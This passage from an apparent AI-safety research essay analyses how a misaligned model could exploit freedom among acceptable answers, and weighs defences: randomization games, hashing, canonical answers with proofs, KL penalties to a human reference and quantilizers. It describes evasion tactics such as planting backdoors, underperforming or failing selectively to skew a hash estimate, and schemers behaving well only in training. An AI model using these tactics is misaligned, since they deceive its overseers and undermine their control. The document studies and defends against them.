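The benchmark satisfies a loose form of the symmetric solutions assumption by construction. For every scenario, Wu and colleagues had a vulnerable version and a repaired one that both passed the functional tests, and the median repair involved 18 lines. Although a similar safe program always existed, the agents usually failed to produce one. Their success rates don't measure the share of acceptable programs that are safe, because the agents followed their habits instead of choosing uniformly, and some reproduced the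 vulnerable original from memory. The tasks also come from code where human programmers had already introduced vulnerabilities, so these rates probably understate how safe ordinary code is.

### Could the game make a good model worse?

In the comments under *Unexploitable search*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says he thinks the game could corrupt an Alice who would otherwise behave well. His reason is that a classifier for a property can also be used to pick out things that lack it, so if Bob can flag vulnerable programs, he can presumably also flag sound ones.

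Suppose Bob has only those two classifiers. If Alice always writes sound code, she loses every round to the second one, because Bob can answer with a vulnerable program that scores equally well. Her only equilibrium strategy is to write vulnerable code half the time, however common vulnerable programs are. If they make up 1% of the acceptable set, the game raises their share of her output from the 1% of a uniform choice to 50%. In the ten-flaw program, where nearly every version is vulnerable, it would lower the share to 50%. Greenblatt saw no way to reduce the share from half to almost zero, so he thought the proposal would fail.

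Pfau first replied that the assumption had obscured his own intuition. He expects a model that samples in proportion to reward to be good nearly all the time, because the great majority of acceptable answers are good. An Alice who always gives good answers is therefore already close to choosing uniformly. If 10 of 1,000 acceptable answers are bad, avoiding them reduces the entropy of her choice by only 0.014 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for always picking a bad one.

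The game's win-or-lose payoff barely distinguishes an Alice who is always bad from one who is always good, since Bob can gain at most 0.1 percentage points against either. But he can find that gain more easily against the Alice who is always bad. If each of his 1,000 classifiers leaves one answer unflagged, 990 of them win every round against her, while only 10 do so against the Alice who is always good.

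Greenblatt answered that this relies on the maximum-entropy optimum, and that Pfau and Irving had introduced prompts to avoid that optimum. Pfau agreed that a restricted set of classifiers is a significantly different case and made a second argument for that case. He expects prompts relevant to safety to be a small part of Bob's options. If Alice behaves well by default, Bob would look for things she rarely does, and most of those are harmless. Playing against him would mainly keep her answers varied.

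Suppose Bob has 100 prompts, each of which leaves a different group of programs unflagged. Two of the groups contain only vulnerable programs, and the rest contain only sound ones. At equilibrium Alice picks from each group 1% of the time, so 2% of her programs are vulnerable. Greenblatt's figure of one half corresponds to two groups, one of them vulnerable. Pfau's argument therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because an Alice who would have written no vulnerable code now writes some.

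Pfau also gave two reasons why negated classifiers shouldn't matter much. The first is that harmful goals are hard to satisfy together without the answer looking bad, but their negations are not. For example, a program can easily avoid 50 different weaknesses but can hardly contain all 50 and still pass. The second is that Bob prefers fine-grained classifiers, ones that leave few answers unflagged, and so favours one direction of each prompt. But he may well favour the harmful direction, because when vulnerable programs are rare, a prompt that asks for one leaves fewer answers unflagged than a prompt that asks for sound code.

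### Three levels of requirement

Whether any of this is acceptable depends on what the developer needs. In the same exchange, Pfau described three possible requirements, each with its own assumption about Bob's classifiers.

The weakest is *no mode collapse*, meaning that the model's output has not shrunk to a few kinds of answer. For research advice, Alice's proposals must cover almost every experiment that reasonable starting prompts would lead to. Pfau assumes it is enough here for Alice to satisfy almost all of Bob's classifiers with some small probability. Even if the model named the revealing experiment only 5% of the time, the laboratory's chance of missing it for a whole year would be about 7%. But Alice could satisfy almost all of the classifiers and still never name D.

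The next requirement is *low correlation over side objectives*, meaning that Alice's answers must not all serve the same hidden objective. Suppose she writes one program a week for a year, 52 in all. Each has one flaw that helps one of eight possible plans, and a plan needs 20 flaws to succeed. If she could choose the flaws, a misaligned Alice would finish a plan in 20 weeks. If the game makes her spread them evenly at random, each plan gets 6.5 flaws on average, and the chance that any plan reaches 20 is less than 1 in 50,000. This assumes that Alice has to spread her choices over all the classifiers relevant to safety, which Pfau notes may be a stronger demand than covering almost all classifiers of every kind.

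He thinks both requirements can be met, because few answers can satisfy many different classifiers at once. An answer that served many harmful goals should be visibly bad, so the reward or a separate audit would catch it.

High-stakes settings have the strictest requirement, that the total probability of serving *any* harmful objective be low. Bob would then need far more classifiers that no harmful answer can satisfy, so that Alice would have to be good to win. Pfau calls this a very strong assumption and doubts that it holds for backdoors in code when the classifiers are prompts. He concedes that this is essentially Greenblatt's point. The difficulty, as before, is that some weaknesses can't be singled out by any short prompt. For example, a programmer can follow "Use a database instead of files" with or without adding a backdoor.

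### How many flaws the harm needs

The ten-place program shows how much the safety of a random acceptable answer depends on the kind of harm. The 1,024 versions and the uniform choice stay the same, and we vary only the number of flaws that must occur together before an attacker can get in.

| Flaws needed for harm | Share of random programs that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 94.5% |
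| 5 | 62.3% |
| 8 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

In all five rows, a misaligned model that chose freely would produce a harmful program every time. Choosing at random therefore removes nearly all of the harm when ten flaws must work together, but almost none when any single flaw is enough. The earlier calculation with 1,000 wordings is closer to the ten-flaw case, because the harm there came from a sustained tilt. Security is often closer to the single-flaw case, since one exploitable parser makes a program insecure however well the rest is written.

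Both kinds of harm can occur in research. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that do alignment research without any hidden objective. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is safe, all relying on the same framework for understanding how models behave. If that framework is wrong, all ten papers fail together, even if none contains an error of its own. If any given framework has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten papers rely on a wrong one is 20% when they share a framework, compared with about 1 in 10 million when they use ten unrelated ones.

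Choosing research methods at random could reduce this correlation if the acceptable methods rest on different assumptions. It would not affect biases that the human reviewers share, which Bowkis and colleagues list as another source of correlation.

They also describe a failure within single outputs. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Outputs with these mistakes pass the check and count as acceptable. A model that picks at random from the acceptable outputs will keep making these mistakes as often as they occur in that set.

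### What an aligned model loses

Randomizing also has a drawback when the model is trustworthy. A good adviser uses judgement to choose among the answers that pass a check, and a random choice discards that judgement.

Wu and colleagues reran four of the agents, adding one sentence to ask that the implementation also be secure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of tasks with working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share with working code fell from 89.1% to 87.6%. Two other agents gained about 16 and 17 percentage points, and the fourth gained only 1. Since the functional tests were the same, most of the improvement came from better choices among programs that would pass them. A model that picked uniformly among the passing programs would gain nothing from the extra sentence, because the sentence doesn't change which programs pass.

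In the laboratory, suppose an aligned model can pick the revealing experiment every week, even though it can't justify the choice to the scientist. It finds 52 revealing experiments a year, while a random choice finds 13 on average and a misaligned model finds none. If *m* is the probability that the model is misaligned, trusting it yields 52(1 − *m*) experiments on average, so randomizing is better only when *m* is above 75%. If an aligned model would find the revealing experiment only half the time, the threshold falls to 50%. If it has no insight, randomizing loses nothing. These thresholds count only missed experiments, and they would be much lower if a misaligned model could use its choice to do something worse.

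*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses a similar trade-off formally. A hospital gains 1 for each patient it rightly treats and loses 1 for each it treats needlessly. It knows what fraction of patients need treatment, but not which ones. It can give an AI an extra attribute of the patients and ask how that attribute relates to needing treatment. The AI's report must match the known fraction, so a misaligned AI can tell only lies that match it, much as the laboratory's model gives only sound proposals.

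Suppose 30% of patients need treatment, and the hospital reveals an attribute that singles out a fraction *q* of them, up to 30%. In the best case the AI is aligned and those are all patients in need, which is worth *q*. In the worst case none of them needs treatment and the AI reports that they all do, which costs *q*. If the hospital puts weight α on the worst case, the attribute is worth

$$(1-\alpha)q-\alpha q=(1-2\alpha)q.$$

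The hospital should therefore set *q* as high as is useful when α is below ½, and tell the AI nothing when α is above ½. Partial discretion is never better than both extremes, which Fudenberg and Liang prove for any population in which fewer than a third or more than two thirds of each known subgroup need treatment.

In between, a misaligned AI has more room to lie. If 40% of patients need treatment and the attribute picks out exactly those, the AI can report that the other 60% have a high need. The hospital then treats 60% of its patients, all of them needlessly. Full trust now gains 0.4 at best and loses 0.6 at worst. An attribute that singles out just under 20% of patients limits both the gain and the loss to about 0.2, and this compromise is best when α is between ⅓ and ½.

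When the probability of misalignment is above ½, withholding the attribute is better in both cases. The laboratory's threshold was higher, at 75%, because the aligned model yields 39 more revealing experiments a year than a random choice would, while the misaligned one yields only 13 fewer.

The hospital example has a single decision and an AI that is either fully aligned or fully misaligned. Partial discretion can be worth more over many tasks, at least when harm requires coordination between choices. In the earlier program with 1,000 two-way choices, suppose that harm follows only if at least 600 of them serve the hidden objective. The developer could let the model decide 100 choices and toss coins for the other 900. A misaligned model would then need at least 500 of the coin tosses to go its way, which happens about once in 2,000 programs. An aligned model could still use its judgement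 on the 100 choices where it mattered most. This approach fails if a single bad choice is enough to cause the harm.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, reach a compatible conclusion about which decisions to delegate. They show that someone willing to delegate *every* decision to an agent must, on learning the agent's beliefs and values, come to share its preferences. Delegating only a particular kind of decision can be rational despite considerable misalignment, if the agent's judgement is accurate enough. Their model assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, which real AI systems may not do. A developer who followed this reasoning would randomise selectively. They might draw lots for which experiment to run, where a hidden preference could do lasting damage, and let the model decide how to run it.

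## Narrowing the acceptable set until little choice is left

A developer can also leave the model fewer answers to choose from. If extra conditions rule out all but one acceptable answer, a misaligned model has no choice to exploit, and the developer doesn't need to check whether it chooses at random.

### Hashing the answer

A *hash function* turns a text into a short string of bits. The developer picks a hash function at random for each request and accepts an answer only if it passes the usual check and all *k* of its hash bits are zero. About one in $2^k$ acceptable answers meets the second condition, regardless of content.

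The simplest hashes use parity. Each version of the program with ten places where either of two wordings works can be written as ten bits. The developer picks some of the places at random, say the second, third and seventh, and tosses a coin to decide whether the bits there must add up to an odd or an even number. Each version has a 50% chance of meeting this condition. For any two different versions, whether one meets it is independent of whether the other does. The counting method in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) relies on this independence. One condition keeps about 512 of the 1,024 versions, five keep about 32, and ten keep about one.

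A developer who doesn't know N can estimate it by raising *k* until the reward drops. Let μ = N/$2^k$ be the expected number of surviving answers. The chance that at least one survives is between μ/(1 + μ) and μ. For the program, this chance is at least 89% when *k* is 7 and at most 12.5% when *k* is 13. The reward therefore drops around *k* = 10, which is log₂ N. Repeating the test with new hashes makes the estimate more precise. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving note that *k* should vary between inputs, since some requests allow far more answers than others.

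### Isolating a single solution

This technique comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Some puzzles have solutions that are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find, and the number of solutions can range from zero to exponentially many. *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions* (Valiant and Vazirani, 1986) showed that this variation isn't what makes the puzzles hard. Adding random conditions can reduce many solutions to one, so a fast method for puzzles with a single solution would lead to a fast randomized method for all of them.

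Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 18*, proves that if a puzzle has between $2^{k-2}$ and $2^{k-1}$ solutions, a random *k*-bit hash leaves exactly one with probability at least 1/8. If *k* has to be guessed, this bound falls to 1/(8*n*) for a puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables. Dell, Kabanets and colleagues (2011), in *Is Valiant–Vazirani's Isolation Probability Improvable?*, show that methods that add conditions without looking at the puzzle can't do better than roughly 1/*n*. They also give evidence that no efficient method of any kind succeeds more than two thirds of the time. A developer therefore can't rely on leaving exactly one answer.

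To see how much a little leftover choice matters, suppose the laboratory applies a fully random hash to its four proposals and draws a new hash whenever no proposal survives. The model still avoids D, so it names D only when the hash has ruled out A, B and C.

| Hash bits (*k*) | Draws that leave no proposal | Revealing experiments per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 6% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 32% | 8.0 |
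| 3 | 59% | 10.5 |
| 5 | 88% | 12.4 |

A uniform random choice would give 13. Setting *k* to log₂ N, which is 2 here, leaves the model free to avoid D in more than a third of the weeks when a random choice would have picked it. Raising *k* by a few bits removes most of that freedom, but the laboratory then has to discard most of its draws.

### The cost of a long hash

If the model can only write answers and test them, it has to try about $2^k$ acceptable answers to find one that passes. That is roughly a million for *k* = 20, which might be feasible for a short answer, but about $10^{301}$ for *k* = 1,000. A computer making a trillion attempts per second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than $10^{30}$.

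Pfau and Irving reject the method for this reason. They expect *k* to reach the thousands in practice, because a model could hide vulnerabilities across hundreds of lines of code by varying the whitespace, comments or variable names. They conclude that a practical solution needs a protocol whose approximate equilibria are efficient for some other reason.

Their examples are also the easiest choices to remove without a hash. A program can standardize the spacing of any code, delete the comments (though these help human readers) and rename the variables in a fixed pattern, so that the model's choices there no longer reach anyone. Choices that might affect what the code does are much harder to standardize, because no general method can decide whether two programs always behave the same way.

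Trial and error isn't always necessary, because parity conditions are linear equations. If all $2^{1000}$ combinations of 1,000 two-way choices are acceptable, a computer can solve 1,000 such equations in a few hundred million steps, which takes well under a second. But in that case the developer could just toss a coin to pick each of the 1,000 wordings.

In some tasks between these extremes, only some combinations work, but the check can be written as a logical formula. Meel, Vardi and colleagues (2015), in *Constrained Sampling and Counting*, combine parity conditions with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Their sampler, UniGen, first estimates the number of solutions. It then uses parity conditions to divide them into small cells of roughly equal size, picks a cell at random, lists the solutions in it and picks one at random. UniGen guarantees that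 each solution's probability of being picked is within a chosen factor of 1/N, where N is the number of solutions.

UniGen handled formulas with about half a million variables. On a problem with about 16,000 solutions, Meel and colleagues drew four million samples and could not statistically distinguish them from uniform samples. Long parity conditions slow the solvers. *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting* (Meel and Akshay, 2020) shortens these conditions while keeping strong guarantees on the solution count.

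A developer who can use such a sampler doesn't need to trust the model's choice. This could work for configuring a system under fixed rules, for instance. In the laboratory, however, the scientist can recognise a sound experiment but has no formula for one.

### Restricting the wording instead of the experiment

In its list of topics for theorists, UK AISI raises two further problems with hashing. The first is that a model can keep rewording its preferred answer until the text hashes to zero.

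In the earlier case, each of the four proposals has 1,000 acceptable wordings, so an eight-bit hash leaves about 16 of the 4,000 texts, or four per proposal. The model can still avoid D unless every wording of A, B and C fails the hash check, which happens about once in 125,000 draws. The first ten bits only reduce the choice of wording. The hash begins to restrict the choice of experiment at around 12 bits, when about one text is left in total. A real proposal of several hundred words might have hundreds of bits of choice in its wording to remove first, and each bit doubles the work of finding a text that passes.

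UK AISI therefore says it is important to isolate and restrict the key elements of the answer. The laboratory could have the model fill in a form with the method, the sample and the quantity to be measured, and hash only the form. Two bits would then have the same effect as 12 did before. But the model could still choose anything the form leaves out, as with entropy over groups of answers.

### A model that makes the set look small

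The second problem is that the developer estimates the size of the acceptable set from the model's own performance. A misaligned model could deliberately start failing early. If a program has $2^{1000}$ acceptable versions and the model stops finding answers at *k* = 10, the developer will conclude that there are only about a thousand. With *k* set to 10, the developer believes that about one answer remains, when about $2^{990}$ do.

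Early failure wouldn't look strange, because honest models also fail early. A model allowed a million attempts will start failing at around *k* = 20 whether N is $2^{20}$ or $2^{1000}$. The drop in reward reflects the size of the acceptable set or the size of the search the model can manage, whichever is smaller, so it doesn't measure the number of acceptable answers when N is large.

Answers from other sources can expose some of this. If people and a weaker, trusted model have collected 1,024 different acceptable programs, about 32 of them should pass a five-bit hash. A model that claims it can't find any is underperforming, and the developer can show it one. But the collection only establishes a minimum for N, because it doesn't reveal how many more answers only the stronger model can find.

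The model can also fail selectively. When the laboratory uses a two-bit hash, 32% of draws leave no proposal, and another 11% leave only D. If the model reports in both cases that it found nothing, the laboratory draws a new hash and the model never has to propose D. Over a year, the model would report failure on about 22 of the 52 first draws, instead of the expected 16. A difference that small could be bad luck, and the laboratory can't calculate how many failures to expect because it doesn't know that N is 4.

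### Designating one answer in advance

A developer can avoid random conditions by naming one acceptable answer, such as the shortest or the first alphabetically, as the *canonical* one, so that the task has only one right answer.

In *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications*, Gat and Goldwasser (2011) studied algorithms that make random choices but, with high probability, return the same correct answer every time. Researchers now call them *pseudo-deterministic*. One common design settles the answer bit by bit. It checks whether any solution starts with 0, keeps the 0 if so and otherwise takes 1, then repeats this for the next bit. For the ten-place program, ten such checks find the first passing version in dictionary order.

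Gat and Goldwasser proved that a search problem has a pseudo-deterministic algorithm exactly when it can be reduced to yes-or-no questions that a fast randomized algorithm answers reliably. In his comments on their paper, Oded Goldreich points out that if some questions have no reliable answer, different runs may answer them differently and so end at different solutions.

Some problems are hard to narrow to a single answer even when finding *a* solution is easy. A computer can quickly find a large prime by testing random numbers, but a second run will find a different one. The obvious choice is the first prime above a given number, which computers find easily in practice, but nobody has proved that the search is always short. *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) said that no polynomial-time method for reliably finding the same prime was yet known, and *Polynomial-Time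 Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes* (2023) has since reported progress.

### Proving that an answer is the canonical one

Gat and Goldwasser's algorithms assume that whoever runs them follows the instructions. A misaligned model might not, so the developer also needs proof that the model's answer is the canonical one. Goldwasser and colleagues define such a proof as an exchange between a powerful, untrusted prover and a weaker verifier. An honest prover can get the canonical answer accepted with probability at least 2/3, while a dishonest prover can get a different answer accepted with probability at most 1/3. Repeating the exchange can bring the first probability close to 1 and the second close to 0.

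*Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2019) motivates the idea with a problem much like exploitable search. A central authority picks the numbers that everyone's encryption will use. Many choices are valid, but the authority might pick one with a weakness that only it knows about. If it has to prove that its numbers are the canonical ones, it can't select them for such a weakness.

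One of their problems is to find a set in one collection that overlaps every set in another. As an illustration, suppose the laboratory needs a reagent kit that can run two tests. Test X needs reagent *a* or *d*, and test Y needs *b* or *c*. The catalogue lists four kits in this order:

1. *a* and *d*
2. *b* and *c*
3. *a* and *c*
4. *b* and *d*

Kits 3 and 4 both work. An AI model that secretly prefers kit 4 could recommend it, and the laboratory would find nothing wrong. Suppose instead that the canonical answer is the first kit in the catalogue that works. To get kit 3 accepted, the model points out that *a* covers test X and *c* covers test Y, that kit 1 can't run Y, and that kit 2 can't run X. The laboratory checks each statement against the lists. To get kit 4 accepted, the model would have to name a test that kit 3 can't run, but kit 3 can run them all.

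Checking takes time roughly proportional to the total length of the lists, while researchers conjecture that finding a working set takes time roughly proportional to the square of that length. For lists with a million entries in total, checking takes about a million steps and finding would take about a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

The proof leaves the model only the choice of whether to answer or fail. It can still use that choice to send up to one bit per task, but every failure is visible and the model gets no reward when it fails.

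### When the proof is out of reach

Such a proof has two parts: one shows that the answer works, and the other shows that no earlier answer in the order does. The second part is usually the harder one. It is easy in the kit example because each failing kit has a short explanation of why it fails. For logical formulas in general, nobody knows how to check in polynomial time that a solution is the first one. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if any NP-complete problem (one of the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check) had such a proof with a constant number of exchanges, a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory would be false. Their result applies to any choice of canonical answer, including ones other than the first in the order.

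For research advice, there is also no agreed order to search, because nobody has a list of all possible experiments. If the developer puts written proposals in alphabetical order, the model can word its favourite so that it comes first. Scientists might also disagree about whether a borderline early proposal is sound, which is the unreliable question that Goldreich warns about. A model that argues its case well could sway the decision either way and so regain some control over which proposal counts as first.

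### When the rule itself favours bad answers

A fixed rule, such as choosing the shortest passing version, can do as much damage as a misaligned model. Suppose that in the program with ten possible flaws, each flaw is a missing one-line safety check. The shortest passing version then leaves out all ten checks. A random choice would produce that version about 0.1% of the time, but the rule produces it every time. An attacker who knows the rule can also predict the weakness.

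An apparently neutral rule could cause the laboratory the same problem. Proposal D uses old samples. Suppose A, B and C all use new ones, and the rule picks the proposal whose kind of sample comes first alphabetically. Because "new" comes before "old", D is never chosen, even if the model is perfectly aligned.

Drawing a new order at random for each task removes this bias. The first acceptable answer is then a uniform choice from the acceptable set, determined by the developer's random numbers. This is practical today when the list of candidates is short. If the laboratory had 200 candidate experiments and four of them were sound, the scientist would assess about 40 on average to find the first sound one. But if the model writes the list, it can leave D off, and if people write it, the laboratory gives up the proposals that only the model would have thought of.

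## Staying close to a trusted reference

People can also serve as a standard for answers the model writes itself. The model loses reward for answers that a careful person would be unlikely to give. This method is the main alternative to randomization.

The developer starts from a *reference policy*, a distribution over answers that they trust. If $p_0(y)$ is the reference's probability of giving answer *y* and $p(y)$ is the model's, the *KL divergence* is

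$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence, so β is the price of a nat. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on training language models, describes the same arrangement in training on human preferences, where the model earns a reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference. The best policy under this objective is

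$$p(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. As with FlowRL's target, answers with the same reward keep the proportions they had in the reference, whereas maximum entropy would make them equally likely.

Suppose careful scientists would name D 40% of the time, on a hunch they couldn't defend, and A, B and C 20% each. At the optimum, the model chooses with the same probabilities, and the laboratory gets about 21 revealing experiments a year, compared with 13 from a uniform choice. If the scientists would name D only 2% of the time, which is quite plausible for a laboratory that has already overlooked the mistake, it gets about one. Staying close to a reference preserves human judgement, which randomizing discards, but also preserves human blind spots.

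### What it costs to be unusual

A model that always makes a choice the reference makes once in 1,000 times diverges from the reference by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69, more than two thirds of the range of the visible reward. Small preferences also add up over many choices. If people split evenly on each of the 1,000 two-way choices in a program, a model that uses its preferred wording 60% of the time diverges by about 20 nats, and one that always uses it diverges by 693. The penalty can be computed without knowing which wordings the model prefers.

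Leaving out an answer incurs a much smaller penalty. If a model never gives an answer with reference probability $p_0$, and otherwise follows the reference, the penalty before multiplying by β is only $-\ln(1-p_0)$. That is 0.29 nats if people name D a quarter of the time and 0.05 if they name it 5% of the time. With β = 0.1, the second penalty becomes 0.005, which an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.01 would permit. The penalty is therefore far better at stopping a model from planting strange code than at stopping it from avoiding D.

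Developers don't always use the penalty. Lambert shows a training run on problems with checkable answers in which β was zero, and he calls the resulting curves healthy. In preliminary work at UK AISI, Golechha, Black and Bloom found that the penalty can make a model's written reasoning less faithful to what the model does. This is probably because the reference would rarely produce reasoning that openly plans to game the reward, so a model is penalized less if it games the reward but writes something ordinary.

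### Humans who continue the AI's work

Greenblatt told Pfau in the comments that his favourite approach to exploitable search is a KL penalty with careful people as the reference. The developer stops an AI's output partway through, and a person continues it as effectively and safely as they can. A person can't calculate how likely they were to write a particular sentence, so the developer trains a second model to imitate these continuations and estimate that probability. The developer then penalizes the AI for diverging from the imitator.

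*An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of Greenblatt's ideas, explains why people have to continue the AI's text and can't just write whole answers. It assumes that the model trained to imitate people may be a *schemer*, a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. Suppose there are a billion short classification tasks, such as judging whether a piece of code has a bug. People label a random 1%, and the model learns to imitate them and then does the rest. The model can't tell which tasks are in training, so if it fails on purpose, it will soon do so on a training task and training will correct it. The write-up estimates that the model would deliberately fail at most about 1 task in 10 million. It cites experiments on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. On answers of about 100 tokens, one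 to four demonstrations of correct behaviour seemed to remove most of the deliberate failures.

This argument fails for long answers. Halfway through a project proposal, the model may notice small mistakes that no person would have made. It can conclude that it wrote the text itself, so this isn't a training task and nobody will correct the ending. A schemer could then behave perfectly on the human-written 1% and badly on everything else.

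The fix is to include AI-written openings in the training data. In the exact version, people supply only the next word, and the developer trains a separate model for each position in the answer, which costs too much for long texts. In the practical version, the developer cuts an AI's answer into chunks, and a person writes the next chunk after each one. The chunks have to be short enough that the imitator can't recognise its own writing from a single chunk. The write-up suggests about 200 words for models like those of its time, at an expected cost of less than ten times that of having people write full answers. After a reader objected, the write-up acknowledged that both methods closely follow forward training and DAgger, two known techniques from imitation learning.

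For a KL penalty, the chunks may have to be much shorter, because the text comes from a model trained on reward and may look nothing like human writing. That would let the imitator detect sooner that nobody will use its continuation.

Greenblatt prefers this to the randomization game because it directly penalizes behaviour that would look highly anomalous in a person, which he thinks probably correlates with exploitation. He would also combine it with other penalties, as long as each correlates with harmless output and together they leave few solutions. He distrusts the cheaper choice of reference, a *base model* that has only learned to predict text, because a capable one might be scheming and one too weak to scheme might be much less capable than a person.

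Pfau at first took the proposal for an ordinary penalty on tokens, with the same weakness as token entropy. After looking at Greenblatt's earlier post, he withdrew that criticism and objected instead that the reference can't guide the model past human ability and that the method needs a continuing supply of fresh human work. He had in mind AI systems doing AI research at or above human level, and he didn't want to assume that developers would have sufficiently capable people or a steady supply of their work. He said he could imagine being convinced if developers had cheap access to such people.

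Both objections seem serious to me. One percent of a billion tasks is 10 million, which at an hour each would take one person 5,000 years of full-time work. Above human level, the penalty also doesn't separate brilliance from sabotage. A proof that a good mathematician would find one time in a million receives a penalty of 14 nats, the same as an equally improbable backdoor.

Pfau also wondered how long training would take to remove a bad beginning, such as when the first solution the model finds imports an insecure software package in its first few lines. A person continuing from there may reasonably use the package, so only the opening would look unusual, and the penalty would do little to change the rest.

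### Quantilizers

A KL penalty limits an average, so it can still allow rare disasters. With a limit of 10 nats, a model can do something half the time even if its reference does it only once in a billion times. A *quantilizer* limits the probability of each answer separately.

Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. A quantilizer sorts the reference's answers by expected utility, which here would be the visible reward, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in the reference's proportions. No answer becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, because all the probability comes from a slice of size *q*. For any harm $c(y)\ge 0$, it follows that

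$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[c]=\sum_y p(y)\,c(y)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_y p_0(y)\,c(y).$$

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), picking from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much expected harm as following the reference, and picking from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. The developer doesn't have to know what the harm is for these limits to hold. This method, called quantilizing, also achieves the most utility of any rule with the same limit on harm.

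A quantilizer with *q* = 1/22,026 uses the same 10 nats as the model above. If the reference does something terrible once in a billion answers, this quantilizer does it at most about once in 45,000. A developer can get a similar guarantee by drawing 100 answers from the reference and using the one with the highest visible reward, since no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely.

When many answers tie at the top, as in an acceptable set, a quantilizer chooses among them in the same proportions as the reference distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the appeal with a heap of apples, one of them rotten. Someone who picks at random among good-enough apples will probably be fine, without having to be sure of any particular apple. But the paper also asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and the method doesn't answer that.

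The guarantee also weakens over many tasks. In the example of 1,000 two-way choices, suppose the reference tosses a fair coin for each. If the developer quantilizes each choice separately with *q* = ½, the rule allows a wording's probability to double from 50% to 100%, so that it appears every time. But the pattern of all 1,000 wordings then becomes $2^{1000}$ times as likely. An attacker's preferred pattern would become this likely if the visible reward very slightly favoured the wordings in it. Quantilizing the whole program at once with *q* = ½ would at most double the probability of any pattern, but nobody can do that for tasks that arrive one at a time over a year. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

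Quantilizers can also do badly when ordinary human actions cause large harms that are offset by equally large benefits. They may multiply the harms and lose the benefits, since the limit applies only to harm. Carey (2019) worked out when this matters in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If the part of the designer's goal that the score omits has an upper limit, quantilizing gives the best worst-case guarantee. If that part has only a lower limit, either plain imitation or plain maximisation gives a better one.

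Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a two-dimensional robot had to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. An agent trained only to maximise the score leaned and fell over. The quantilizers imitated the best-scoring human demonstrations and beat the maximisers in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, one setting, the top 1%, was clearly better at hopping, but quantilizing was somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of those, video pinball, was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which is more than these results support.

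Limiting optimization also reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that quantilizer-like methods would restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, and that their benefits therefore probably wouldn't justify the lost performance.

### When the reference is only a prediction

Greenblatt's proposal replaces careful people with a model that predicts them. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI can stay close to such a model and still act differently from the people the model predicts.

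Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence can be small between a trusted person and an imitator, and between the imitator and a model, but large between the model and the person. Suppose the person never deletes the laboratory's backups, and the imitator, which can't rule this out, gives deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000. The imitator still predicts the person very well, with a divergence of only 0.001 nats. A model that behaves exactly like the imitator has a divergence of zero from it. But the model's divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes deletes the backups and the person never does.

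Training a model on reward pushes it to find such gaps. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal predictor that considers every computable theory of how the person behaves and gives simpler theories more weight. Each theory has a variant that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, such as two alarms ringing at once for the first time, and then predicts that the person will pursue the reward by any means. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the variant's program is only a few bits longer, and it fits all data from before the event as well as the original theory does.

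Suppose the variant needs 20 more bits than the original theory. The imitator then gives it about a millionth of the original's weight. After the event, a model can follow the variant from then on with a total penalty of at most about 14 nats, because once the model has switched, the imitator comes to predict what it does. If the penalty were measured against the actual person instead, a thousand actions that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance would add up to 6,900 nats.

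More data hardly helps, because the bound doesn't depend on how much the predictor has already seen. New data only reduces the number of simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The trained agent played a teacher in a written conversation, while the original Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference. The agent earned reward when another program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. They held the agent's total divergence from the reference to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

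With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half of the maximum reward. Most of the divergence from the reference came in the first few turns. After that, the reference was also more likely to stay silent, so the agent's silence added little divergence. With 10 nats, the agent could stay silent only part of the time. Another language model, asked which teacher was better, chose the original Mixtral over the 10-nat agents in 85% of comparisons and over the 20-nat agents in 89%.

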